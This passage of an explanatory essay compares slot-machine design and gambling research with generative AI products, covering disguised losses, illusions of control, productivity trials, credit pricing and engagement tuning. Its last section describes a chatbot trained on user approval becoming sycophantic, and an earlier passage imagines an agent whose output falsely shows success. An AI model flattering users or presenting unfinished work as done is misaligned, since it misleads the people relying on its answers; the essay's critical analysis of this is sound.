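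What people call a near miss may affect how much attention they give it. Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, trained 24 recreational gamblers to associate near misses with either the word "loss" or the word "almost", and tracked their eyes as they played. Afterwards, the "loss" group paid less attention to near misses than the "almost" group did. A coding agent often supplies the label itself, in the summary that ends its turn. A summary that calls a crashing program "almost complete" might encourage another attempt. This is a guess from a very small experiment, which measured where people looked and not how long they played.

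### Losses disguised as wins

On an old three-reel machine, a spin either wins or loses the whole stake. Modern machines let the player bet on many lines at once, including diagonals and zigzags, so a spin can also pay back only part of the stake. Barton and colleagues give the example of a player who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, 75 credits in all. A few lines win and the machine pays 30 credits. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the music and animations of a win.

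Disguised losses can outnumber real wins. In *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Larche and colleagues (2017) modelled a simulator on a commercial nine-line game. Each block of 250 spins contained 35 real wins, 67 disguised losses and 148 ordinary losses. The simulator therefore presented 102 spins as wins, although the player lost money on about two thirds of them.

The evidence that disguised losses mislead people is more consistent than the evidence on near misses. Five studies in Barton and colleagues' review found that players overestimated how often they had won, and in two of them the error depended on how many disguised losses the players had seen.

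*Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from 136 regular slot players at a casino in Ontario. Each player played 250 spins on 20 lines and 250 spins on one line. Every spin cost 20 cents, and the return to player was 92.4% in both conditions.

| Result in 250 spins | 20-line game | One-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses | 168 | 237 |
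| Disguised losses | 49 | 0 |
| Real wins | 33 | 13 |
| Average real win | $1.23 | $3.55 |

A hidden sensor measured how hard players pressed the button to start the next spin. They pressed about equally hard after disguised losses and small wins, and less hard after ordinary losses. Three quarters of the players preferred the 20-line game, but it also had more than twice as many real wins, so disguised losses alone can't explain the preference.

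Changing the sound may not be enough to correct the mistake. *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour* describes a test in which disguised losses came with unpleasant sounds. The sounds affected players' mood, but they did not make estimates of wins more accurate among people who played that version first. The cheerful animations had stayed in place, which may be why. (British rules now forbid online slots to celebrate such payouts at all.)

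With generative AI, the equivalent is an output that looks finished but is worth less than what the user put into it. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Rachel Thomas (2026), a data scientist at the AI organisation fast.ai, makes this comparison for "vibe coding", the practice of producing large amounts of software by prompting, often without intending to read the code. Thomas argues that the sight of an agent at work and the quantity of code it produces can act like the winning sounds of a slot machine. The user may discover only weeks or months later that the code has bugs or is too complicated to change.

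Her main example is the well-known programmer Armin Ronacher. In *Agent Psychosis* (2026), he recalls that when he first got hooked on the coding agent Claude, he hardly slept and spent two months "excessively prompting the thing". He built many tools and felt very good about quite a few of them, but later realised that he wasn't using them or that they didn't work as he had thought.

Testing can expose a tool that doesn't work, but it won't reveal that a working tool was a bad choice of project because nobody needs it. Ronacher suggests that this second mistake is easier to make now that building something has become much easier than polishing it or putting it to use.

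A disguised loss is harder for a programmer to detect than for a slot player. The slot machine's screen shows both the stake and the payout, so the player can subtract one from the other. The programmer spends hours and fees on software whose value may not be clear for months. However, slot designers choose to play winning music over a loss, whereas an unfinished program often looks finished without anyone intending it.

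The programmer can also test the result, which a gambler cannot do with a spin. Suppose an agent builds an online shop whose checkout page displays "Payment received" whether or not the bank approved the card. The page looks perfect in a demonstration, but trying a card that the bank will decline exposes the fault in a minute. Testing protects less when the same agent writes the tests, because a misunderstanding in the code may also be in the tests.

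Sometimes the user feels the win and someone else bears the loss. Ronacher maintains open-source projects, where volunteers review code that strangers send in. He complains that contributors can generate a change in a minute but reviewing it takes an hour. The contributors feel that they have helped and are hurt when he turns them down. A slot player's losses may also harm his family, but he doesn't think he has helped them by playing.

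### The illusion of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for an expectation of personal success higher than the odds justify. Later researchers have defined it in several ways, as *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?* notes, but in gambling it usually means treating a game of chance as if it involved skill.

Some slot machines have a button that makes the spinning reels stop sooner. It can't change where they stop, because the result is already fixed. In an experiment by Ladouceur and Sévigny, most players nevertheless believed that the button influenced the symbols, and people played twice as many spins when they had it.

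Dixon, Larche and colleagues looked for the same belief among casino patrons in Ontario, where signs on the machines explain that the stop button affects only the speed of play. Of the 125 who answered, 13.6% agreed that using the button had made wins more likely, and 16% agreed that near misses reflected their skill. People with more severe gambling problems were somewhat more likely to hold these beliefs. Players also pulled the spin control harder in the version with a stop button. They may have been trying to time it, or they may simply have found the task more physical. Everyone played a fixed number of spins, so the study could not confirm that the button prolongs play.

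People can develop an illusion of control without any special button. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to give a medicine to imaginary patients, who usually recovered with or without it. Pathological gamblers rated the medicine's effect at 71 on average and a comparison group rated it at 57, when the correct rating was zero. In both groups, those who gave the medicine more often tended to think it worked better.

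This last result suggests an explanation. The effect of an action is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(success with the action) − P(success without it)

If 80% of patients recover with or without a treatment, the treatment has no effect. But someone who treats 95 out of 100 patients sees about 76 recoveries after treatment and has only five untreated patients for comparison. *Illusions of causality* discusses an older finding that people see more control when they are the ones acting, and suggests that personal involvement may matter partly because involved people act more often. People's expectations also follow their past results, even when they are predicting openly random events, according to *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*.

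Users of generative AI can easily make the same mistake with prompt tricks. Someone who ends every image prompt with "award-winning, highly detailed" may see many good pictures but can't tell whether the phrase helped, because they never leave it out. Someone who adds the phrase only after a bad result can't tell either, because an unusually bad picture will probably be followed by a better one anyway.

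Most people don't have the patience to test a trick properly. Suppose adding a phrase to a prompt raises the share of usable pictures from 50% to 60%, a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, a user would need to judge nearly 400 pictures made with the phrase and nearly 400 made without it. If she tries a useless phrase three times, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three pictures will be usable, and she may then recommend the phrase to her friends.

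Unlike pressing the stop button, writing a better prompt does improve the odds. Prompting is therefore partly a skill, and an AI user's mistake is usually to overestimate the influence she does have.

There is some evidence that people get better at writing prompts through repeated tries. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend analysed series of prompts that Midjourney users wrote while revising a request. The prompts changed in predictable ways from one try to the next. Some changes seemed to add details the user had left out, and others seemed to move towards a style of wording the model handled better.

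The study is early evidence about one product, and it did not compare users with a group who got random feedback. Some of the prompting tricks people pick up will also be superstition, and some that do work will stop working when the company releases a new model. Users may keep adding a phrase to their prompts because it once helped.

Coding agents give users a more complicated kind of control. Thomas objects that an agent often lets the user choose between several ways to proceed, which makes the user feel in charge even though the options may be ones the programmer would never have come up with. This is a fair warning for someone who can't judge the options, but a programmer who can, and who sometimes rejects them all, has as much control as a manager who chooses between proposals from staff.

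### Dark flow

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for full absorption in activities such as climbing or playing music. In his account, the challenge matches the person's skill and the activity gives clear feedback. The "machine zone" that Schüll's gamblers described is a similar absorption, but in a game that requires no skill and gives misleading feedback. Dixon and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo call this "dark flow".

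In Dixon, Stange and colleagues' casino study, players rated statements such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me". Players with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow, with a correlation of 0.57 in the 20-line game and 0.49 in the one-line game. Players with more symptoms of depression also reported more of it. The researchers suggest that some people gamble to escape from unhappy thoughts, and that frequent small rewards from a machine are effective at keeping those thoughts away.

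A later study from the same laboratory, *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021), found much weaker relationships. Among 110 gamblers, dark flow had a correlation of only about 0.2 with gambling problems and practically none with depression. On a scale from 0 to 4, players rated their absorption at 1.42 in the 20-line game and 1.32 in the one-line game, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. The researchers had interrupted play every 50 spins to ask what people were thinking about, and they believe this probably broke the flow. If so, short interruptions may be an effective way to reduce absorption, but the study had no uninterrupted group for comparison.

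In other experiments, machine design also affected immersion, though not always as expected. Murch and Clark (2018), working at a different laboratory, concluded in *Effects of Bet Size and Multi-Line Play on Immersion and RSA* that playing several lines increases immersion. In *Effects of Audiovisual Cues on Game Immersion during Simulated Slot Machine Gambling*, Arshad, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) had 156 students play a realistic machine with three levels of sound and light. Immersion was greater at the middle level than at the lowest, as predicted, but did not rise further at the highest. The difference appeared among women but not men.

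*Effects of Sensory Feedback on Simulated Online Slot Machine Gambling* reports an online experiment in which richer sounds and animations after wins made people play faster but did not change their bets or how absorbed they said they were. In both this experiment and the student one, the severity of people's gambling problems predicted how absorbed they were. Lights and sounds therefore seem to explain only a small part of why some people get so absorbed.

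Another problem is that the questionnaire measures absorption, which writers and painters also feel, without showing whether it was good or bad for the person. That depends on whether the feedback was misleading and on what the person gave up for the session.

Thomas thinks that vibe coding often fails Csikszentmihalyi's conditions for real flow, because the user can't tell how well she is doing, has a false sense of control and faces a challenge with no clear relation to her skill. Ronacher's two months fit this description. He writes that people who work this way feel productive and, if they mix only with others who do the same, can build whole projects without a reality check. He describes watching someone run a tenth parallel agent session at three in the morning and claim never to have been more productive, and he wonders how often he is that person.

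In the same essay, however, Ronacher calls agents "a huge productivity boost" and mentions a well-prepared job in which an agent translated an entire software library into another programming language quite cheaply. He attributes the difference between his good and bad experiences to whether he supplied the knowledge and judgement or let the agent run without supervision.

In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues studied interviews with developers and their posts on Reddit and LinkedIn. Flow and enjoyment were central to how people described vibe coding, and trust in the AI helped sustain both. Stopping to check the code interrupts the flow, so the people enjoying themselves most may be checking the least. But the study relied on developers' own accounts, so it can't establish whether the work was any good.

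### Felt and measured progress

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared how fast developers felt they were working with how fast they actually worked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The researchers took 246 real tasks from these projects and decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each one. The tools dated from February to June 2025, and most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro.

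Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they thought it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. At that rate, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by a fifth would have thought the same task would take about 149 minutes without it.

Thomas cites this result as a sign that people in dark flow lose the ability to judge their own productivity. The trial doesn't show that, since its main results measure time, not absorption. The developers were already too optimistic before they began, and the experience hardly changed their minds. The simplest explanation is that they started with a high expectation and got little feedback that could correct it, since they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken the other way.

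The developers' error still resembles that of slot players who overestimate their wins. Both groups take part in every round and pay attention, yet misjudge how it went. The machine's sounds contribute to the slot players' error. The developers may have been misled because watching an agent type feels easier than typing, or because waiting is less memorable than working. The trial can't separate these possibilities.

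The slowdown was measured among experts who knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It does not establish that current coding agents, which can do far more without help, cause a similar slowdown.

METR ran a larger follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that developers from the first trial this time finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), while new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

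METR (2026) says these figures are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. If people withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will make it look less useful. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

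When a developer turns down $50 an hour rather than work without an agent, his refusal shows that he values the tool, but it doesn't show how much faster the tool makes him. He may know from experience that it saves him a lot of time, or he may just find the work more pleasant with it. Most slot players similarly prefer the 20-line game, although it pays back no more than the one-line game.

A developer who wants to know whether AI speeds up her work could copy METR's trial by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then recording the hours until the work is finished and accepted. She would need many tasks because they vary so much in length. METR's 246 were too few to distinguish a slowdown of 2% from one of 39%, and someone who completes five tasks a week would need almost a year to collect that many.

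## Paying in credits

A slot machine takes a stake for every spin, but generative AI companies charge in different ways. Another try may cost nothing extra, a set amount such as 40 cents, or an amount the user learns only when the work is done. Many companies also price in credits instead of dollars, and people often complain that credits, like casino chips, make users careless with money.

### How the products charge

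Companies use five main pricing schemes and often combine them. With a flat subscription, the user pays a fixed monthly fee and requests cost nothing extra, though the company may slow down or block the heaviest users. A subscription with an allowance includes a set number of credits each month. Users can also buy prepaid credits, and a top-up adds more when the balance runs low, either on request or automatically. Under metering, the company charges for each token the model reads or writes.

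The video generator Runway gives subscribers an allowance of credits and sells more. According to Runway's *How do credits work?*, the Standard plan includes 625 credits a month, and the Gen-4.5 model uses 12 credits per second of video. A five-second clip therefore uses 60 credits, and the allowance covers ten clips. The plan's credits expire on the monthly billing date, but purchased credits do not. Runway's *Why didn't my credits refresh on the 1st of the month?* gives a price of one cent per purchased credit, so the same clip would cost 60 cents.

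Runway tops up a customer's credits automatically only if the customer turns this on. Runway's *Setting up Auto Refill for Credits* explains that the customer chooses the balance that triggers a payment, the size of each payment and a monthly maximum. If a clip would take the balance below the chosen level, Runway charges the customer and the generation continues without a pause.

Video generators commonly refund credits, but only for technical failures. Runway returns credits if a generation ends in an error, but not if the finished clip ignores the prompt or gives someone the wrong face. "Credits power the generation process itself, not the quality of the output," according to Runway's *Can I have credits refunded?*. Manoila explains in *What is the Generation Failed error and do my credits get refunded?* that the video generator Luma also returns credits when its moderation filter blocks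 a request.

Coding tools increasingly charge for how much work the agent does. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store code, began metering its assistant Copilot in June 2026. One credit is worth one cent, and the $10 plan includes 1,500 credits a month, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. A user who runs out can wait, set a budget for extra use or move to a more expensive plan, which Copilot prompts them to do as they approach the limit.

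A coding agent's failures usually cost the user as much as its successes. Replit's *Billing and refunds* rules out refunds for agent use because the company has already used the computing power. At Lovable, another service that builds apps from descriptions, a user who stops a request halfway pays for the work done so far if the agent has already changed something. A slot machine stops when the player's balance runs out, but a user's balance of OpenAI credits for ChatGPT and Codex can go negative, and the next purchase may first pay off the debt.

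The companion chatbot Replika sells a subscription that renews automatically and has two currencies, coins and gems. Users can buy gems with money and convert them into coins. They can spend either currency on clothes, furniture and changes to the companion's looks or personality, though some rare items require gems, according to Replika's *What are Coins & Gems?*. Users earn a reward for opening the app each day and "a special surprise" on the seventh day in a row, according to another Replika help page. The company's refund policy makes all purchases final. Coins and gems are more like video game currency than like Runway's credits, since users mostly spend them on decorations rather than on attempts at a piece of work.

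### What 1,000 credits buy

Suppose 1,000 credits cost $10 and each clip uses 40 credits. The buyer gets 25 tries at 40 cents each. If one clip in five is usable, a usable clip costs $0.40 / 0.2 = $2 on average, and the buyer can expect five of them.

Results vary a lot between buyers. About one in ten will get no more than two usable clips from the 25 tries, at $5 or more each. About one in nine will get eight or more, at $1.25 or less each. Both groups paid the same total and used the same model, but they will probably give their friends very different opinions of it.

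Actual prices are in the same range. Adobe's *Credit add-on plans* lists 7,000 credits a month for $29.99, enough for up to 70 five-second videos at about 43 cents each. The 10,000-credit plan has a list price of $49.99 and covers up to 100 videos, or about 50 cents each. Customers who assume that the larger plan is cheaper per video would have to calculate the price themselves to see that it isn't.

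Refunds for technical errors save the buyer little. If one request in ten also crashed, the usable clip in the example would cost $2 with refunds and $2.22 without them. Of the $2, $1.60 pays for completed clips that the buyer can't use. A company could instead charge $2 for each clip the customer keeps and nothing for the rest. It would earn the same on average and take on the risk of unusable clips itself, but dishonest customers could copy a clip and then reject it.

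Expiry dates can also encourage use. If 200 credits will disappear at midnight, making five more clips takes only the user's time. She may keep trying to improve a clip that she would have accepted if each try cost 40 cents. A gambler has no such reason to use up a balance, because a gaming machine pays out whatever is left.

### Who profits from another try

The pricing scheme also determines whether a company gains or loses when a user presses the button again.

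| Scheme | What another try costs the user | What it does for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Time | Adds to its computing costs |
| Monthly allowance | Time, if the credits would expire anyway | Adds to its costs, but brings the next purchase closer |
| Prepaid credits | Credits that could have bought something else | Brings the next purchase closer |
| Automatic top-up | Money, with no new decision to pay | Brings in another payment |
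| Metered tokens | Money, often an unknown amount | Earns its profit margin |
| Advertising | Time | Creates room for more adverts |

Under a flat fee, the most profitable customer is one who keeps the subscription but hardly uses it. The company still wants people to find the product valuable enough to renew, but it has little reason to encourage a sixth hour of use in one evening. When GitHub (2026) announced new pricing for Copilot, it explained that under the old pricing a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub had absorbed much of the rising cost of heavy use, and called the old model "no longer sustainable". It also said the change would reduce the need to restrict heavy users.

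Metering reverses this incentive. In the clip example, if each try costs the company 25 cents, it makes a profit of 15 cents per try. At a success rate of one in five, it earns 75 cents per usable clip. If a better model raises the rate to one in two, the customer needs two tries and the company earns 30 cents. It would then have to sell two and a half times as many usable clips to make the same profit.

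It might well do so, since the average price of a usable clip would fall from $2 to 80 cents. Customers can also switch to a rival whose model fails less often. Companies that meter usage therefore gain from repeated attempts, but not necessarily from bad output. Metering would be most worrying where customers find it hard to leave. For example, a programmer whose half-finished app only one company's agent can work with would find it harder to switch than someone who wants a five-second clip.

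One possible advantage of metering is that it can interrupt users who struggle to stop. Copilot users who exhausted their old allowance could carry on with a cheaper model. GitHub ended this when it introduced metering, so running out of credits now interrupts the work unless the user has budgeted for more. The interruption means less when an employer is paying. GitHub lets companies set budgets for individual employees, but a developer may feel no cost until she reaches hers.

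A product funded by advertising makes more money the longer and more often people use it, provided that the adverts earn more than the answers cost to produce. A company that charges a flat fee for a companion chatbot and also sells gems has mixed incentives, because long conversations are expensive to provide but an attached user is more likely to renew and to buy things.

### Whether credits loosen spending

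The usual argument that credits encourage spending is that they reduce the "pain of paying", the discomfort people feel when parting with money. Handing over banknotes is supposed to hurt more than tapping a card, and credits should hurt less still. Consumer research gives this some support. Schomburgk, Belli and Hoffmann (2024), in *Less cash, more splash?*, combined results from 71 papers, covering more than 11,000 participants in 17 countries, and found that people spent more when they paid without cash. They note that the effect could weaken as people get used to paying this way.

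The evidence from gambling is weaker. *Cashless gambling and the pain of paying* (Limbrick-Oldfield, Chua and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with real slot machines in a laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The participants had all played slots recently, but the researchers excluded people with serious gambling problems. Everyone received 40 Canadian dollars to play with and could keep half of the final balance, up to $50.

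In the first experiment, 61 people received the money either in $5 notes, which they counted and fed into the machine, or as a paper voucher like those in local casinos. The machine showed the cash group's balance in dollars and the voucher group's in credits. In the second, 48 people received cash either as a windfall or as pay for 200 correct answers, at 20 cents each, in a dull letter-recognition task. The researchers expected people to gamble more with vouchers than with cash, and more with a windfall than with earned money.

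Neither prediction held. The groups did not differ significantly in average bet, total amount bet or final balance. An analysis of individual spins found some differences, but they were not consistent across the two experiments. For example, the cash group, but not the voucher group, played faster the longer a losing streak lasted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cash restrains people.

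Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues say the form of money may have no effect on gambling, but they also point to weaknesses in their method. Participants gambled with the laboratory's money and may have treated it as a windfall in every condition. The groups were also small. With about 30 people in each, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of around three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

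AI products don't take banknotes, so the comparison between cash and cards doesn't apply to them, but a company can choose whether to show a balance as 990 credits or as $9.90. Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues cite an older experiment in which pathological gamblers said it was less difficult to stop when a counter showed their balance in cash. In a survey of regular gamblers, 86% used the cash display, and 58% of those thought it helped them control their gambling. These are self-reports rather than measurements of spending. The voucher experiment changed both the display and the form of payment, and the two changes together had no clear effect on betting.

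Making payment less convenient may matter more than making it more visible. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes two attempts to restrict banknotes. In an experiment with 779 gamblers, limiting machines to notes of $20 or less did not change behaviour. But after a complete ban on note acceptors, surveys of about 60,000 adolescents found that they played slot machines 20% less often. Surveys like these can't establish that the ban caused the whole fall, but an inconvenience that interrupts play could plausibly have this effect, and automatic top-ups remove that kind of interruption.

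### Rules on virtual currencies

Consumer authorities have acted on virtual currencies without conclusive experimental evidence. Their main concern is whether buyers can tell how much they are paying.

In March 2025, the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, which is made up of national consumer authorities in the European Union, published seven principles for video games in *The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network's Key Principles on In-game Virtual Currencies* (2025). The network says sellers should show the price of every item in real money, next to any price in game currency. They should not make players convert one currency into another, or sell currency only in bundles that don't match item prices. Buyers should be able to return unused currency within 14 days, and sellers should not be free to change its value at will. The network also considers "whales", players who spend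 excessive amounts, potentially vulnerable because they are likely to struggle with impulse control or gambling disorders.

The European Commission (2025) describes the principles as minimum requirements under EU consumer law, but the document does not bind authorities or courts. It covers only currencies in video games, though it interprets laws on unfair commercial practices, consumer rights and contract terms that apply more widely.

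In January 2025, the maker of the game *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that the company had broken children's privacy law and misled players about the odds and cost of loot boxes, which are packs of random prizes. To buy one, players had to exchange dollars for one currency and then convert it several times. Under the settlement, the company must let players buy loot boxes directly with money, disclose the odds and exchange rates, and get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16.

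The FTC's commissioners disagreed about the currency. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the company had misled players about their odds, but thought players could work out the price with simple arithmetic. One loot box cost 160 crystals, or $2.42 to $2.67 depending on the size of the crystal bundle. He compared this to choosing between different-sized jars of peanut butter. He did not rule out that selling virtual slot machines to children could be illegal, but wanted strong evidence of harm first.

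Several of the European principles could easily be applied to AI credits. A video generator could print "60 credits ($0.60)" on the button and sell credits in amounts that match its prices. Runway's smallest purchase, 1,000 credits, covers 16 five-second clips and leaves 40 credits, too few for another clip. Replika could price its furniture in dollars and drop one of its two currencies. A right to return unused credits would be a bigger change, since several companies rule out refunds. Kling AI's *Credits Policy*, from a Chinese video generator, rules them out too. It describes credits as "a virtual currency" and, a few sentences later, states that they are not virtual currencies.

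Ferguson's objection is somewhat persuasive for products with fixed prices. Kling sells 66 credits for a dollar, so a user can easily work out that a job using 100 credits costs $1.52. The objection is much less persuasive for coding agents, because the user doesn't know how many credits a task will take. Lovable's *Credits and usage* lists half a credit for making a button grey and two credits for a landing page with images, but only as examples, and a single request can run for up to ten hours.

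An agent's operator may not be able to quote an exact price in advance, but it can show a running total and stop at a limit. Lovable pauses a long job each time a single message uses another 20 credits and asks whether to continue. Users can raise that threshold or turn the pauses off. These checks protect users better than an exchange rate would, because users see the cost while they can still avoid paying more.

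The rule on disclosing odds is the hardest to apply to generative AI. A company can't state the chance that a customer will like a clip, but it knows how many clips people generate for each one they download. It could publish that ratio, for example as "Customers make six clips for every one they download." This would be a rough guide, since people download some bad clips and discard some good ones, but a new customer would learn more from it than from the price of a single try.

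### Sunk costs instead of chased losses

Gamblers often chase losses, which means that they keep betting to win back what they have lost. *The Frantic Seeking of Credit during Poker Machine Problem Gambling* quotes a 42-year-old man who went "back and forth to the ATM—$50, 50, 50, 50, 50". Each further bet loses money on average, but a big enough win really could restore everything, and the player can raise the stake to make that possible. (Regulators therefore often limit stakes.)

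AI credits buy output and can't be exchanged for money. If the buyer in the example spends $10 on 25 bad clips, even a great 26th clip won't return the $10. She can still keep going because she has already spent so much, which is the sunk-cost fallacy. The main exception is someone who hopes to sell the result. A person who has put $1,000 into an app may see its launch as the way to get the money back. This can feel a lot like chasing gambling losses, although customers, not a random number generator, will decide how much the app earns.

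Continuing after heavy spending can be sensible. If an app will be worth $150 when finished and its owner has already spent $200 on it, she should finish it if it needs another $50 of work, but stop if it needs another $180. As with regenerating a picture, the money already spent matters only as evidence of the remaining cost.

In both of the British Columbia experiments, players given cash they hadn't earned started the next spin sooner as a losing streak grew longer. Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues suggest that this may be an overlooked form of loss-chasing. AI companies could check their logs to see whether users similarly regenerate faster and edit their prompts less after each failure.

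Public evidence on overspending by AI users consists mostly of complaints on company forums. A Replit customer who spends more than $1,000 a month writes in *"Effort Based Pricing" seems real fair* that every major change to the agent costs $120 to $200 in relearning how to use it. Another reports in *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"* paying $32 for a fix that failed. A user of Google's video tool Flow reports in *Google Flow Bug URGENT* that 19 attempts in about an hour and a half produced one video. Ai_Influencer describes in *Flow Omni Flash Pass-Through Bug* losing about 500 credits because the tool kept returning the original video unchanged, which the system counted as a success.

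These people are angry about faults and prices, and none of them describes trying to stop and failing. Someone who spends $1,000 a month on an agent may be running a profitable business with it. Forum posts can't show how common large bills are, since customers with small ones rarely write about them. Billing records would be far more informative, because they could show what share of revenue comes from the heaviest spenders and how often people raise their own monthly spending limit within minutes of reaching it.

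## How AI products are tuned for engagement

Engagement tuning means choosing model behaviour or interface features because they raise time spent, return visits or spending. Pricing can give a company a reason to do this deliberately. The way software companies decide which changes to keep can also gradually lead to heavier use without anyone intending it.

### From a metric to a product

A company picks a number it can measure every day, such as the share of users who come back. Its engineers build several versions of a feature or model and run an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users. The company releases the version with the best number, then repeats the process to improve on it. A company that trains its own models can also train them on users' reactions, which makes the kinds of replies users liked more common.

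The number of return visits is a proxy for something much harder to measure, such as whether the product helped. The two often rise together. If a chatbot gets better at explaining tax forms, more people will return and more people will have benefited. But a version that flatters people may also bring them back, so a rise in return visits doesn't establish that more people benefited.

A/B tests are also better at detecting common gains than rare harms. Suppose a company gives a new version to 50,000 users and compares them with 50,000 who keep the old one. If the share who return the next day rises from 60% to 61%, the company can be confident that the gain is real, because chance would produce such a gap in fewer than one in 500 tests. Suppose the new version also raises the share of users who become unhealthily attached from 0.15% to 0.20%, or from 75 people to 100. That increase of a third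 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the company could miss it even if it was counting such cases.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI came to focus on engagement, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered, since they had previously judged their work by how impressive the technology was. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

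### Hiding a finished picture

Companies rarely publish their A/B tests, but *Seeing Less, Engaging More* (Jiang, Lakhiwal and colleagues) reports a field experiment on a photo-editing platform that had become a suite of AI tools. The experiment involved 20,780 first-time users of the platform's text-to-image tool. Each user wrote a prompt, and the tool made two pictures. The platform randomly showed the user neither picture, one or both before asking them to register. It also varied the message. The neutral version told users that the two works were ready, while the "loss-framed" version told them to register or the platform would discard the pictures.

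The table shows how registration changed, in percentage points, compared with users who saw no picture and got the neutral message. It combines estimates from an analysis that controls for the date.

| Pictures shown before registering | Neutral message | Loss-framed message |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | +2.5 |
| One | +3.4 | +4.5 |
| Both | +2.5 | +2.0 |

With the neutral message, showing a picture worked better than showing none, probably because people could see that the tool worked. The claim that showing one picture works better than showing both is more surprising, and the evidence for it comes largely from the loss-framed message, which warned that the hidden picture would be thrown away. The difference was about 2.5 points with that message, just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but only 0.9 points with the neutral message, which could easily be chance.

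Seeing one picture also led users to generate about 4.7% more images later, compared with 4.3% more for seeing both. The experiment was too small to distinguish these two figures. Both appear to be averages over everyone in the experiment, including people who never registered, so they may reflect extra registrations more than heavier use by each customer.

The platform told the researchers that $0.05 of revenue per generation was a conservative benchmark for similar services. At that rate, a 4.7% rise in generations, or about 0.13 extra per user, is worth less than a cent per user, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that it would bring in about $658,000 a year across 100 million new users. Nobody would notice such a small effect by watching people use the tool, but a company that runs many tests can find dozens of these effects and keep the changes that produce them.

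To find out why partial disclosure might work, the researchers had 403 people use a copy of the tool and rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to register. With the neutral message, showing one picture raised the rating by 1.7 points and showing both raised it by 1.6, again almost the same. According to *Seeing Less, Engaging More*, showing either one picture or both made people value the result more, but only the single picture kept them curious.

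Curiosity alone doesn't seem to be enough to get people to register. In a separate field experiment, 17,536 people uploaded an image for the tool to restyle instead of writing a prompt. Neither hiding results nor threatening to discard them had a clear effect on registration. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these tactics work only when users have put their own ideas into the picture.

In the experiment, the platform created uncertainty by covering up a finished picture, whereas the unpredictable quality Nielsen experienced with Midjourney came from the limits of the technology. But registering for an image generator is not a harm, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone later used it more than they wanted to.

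### Training on approval

Language models can acquire an engaging manner through training as well as interface design. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. One cause is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer gives the model a prompt, scores its replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

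The weights on these signals can determine whether a flattering reply scores higher than an honest one. For example, an honest reply to someone with a poor business plan might score 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall (0.74 to 0.66) if quality has 80% of the weight, but the flattering reply does (0.75 to 0.65) if the two signals count equally. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval has more than a third of the weight.

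OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar shift in GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. For an April 2025 update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

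Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in A/B tests preferred the new model, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so the team had only its impressions to weigh against the favourable test results. The company released HH on 25 April.

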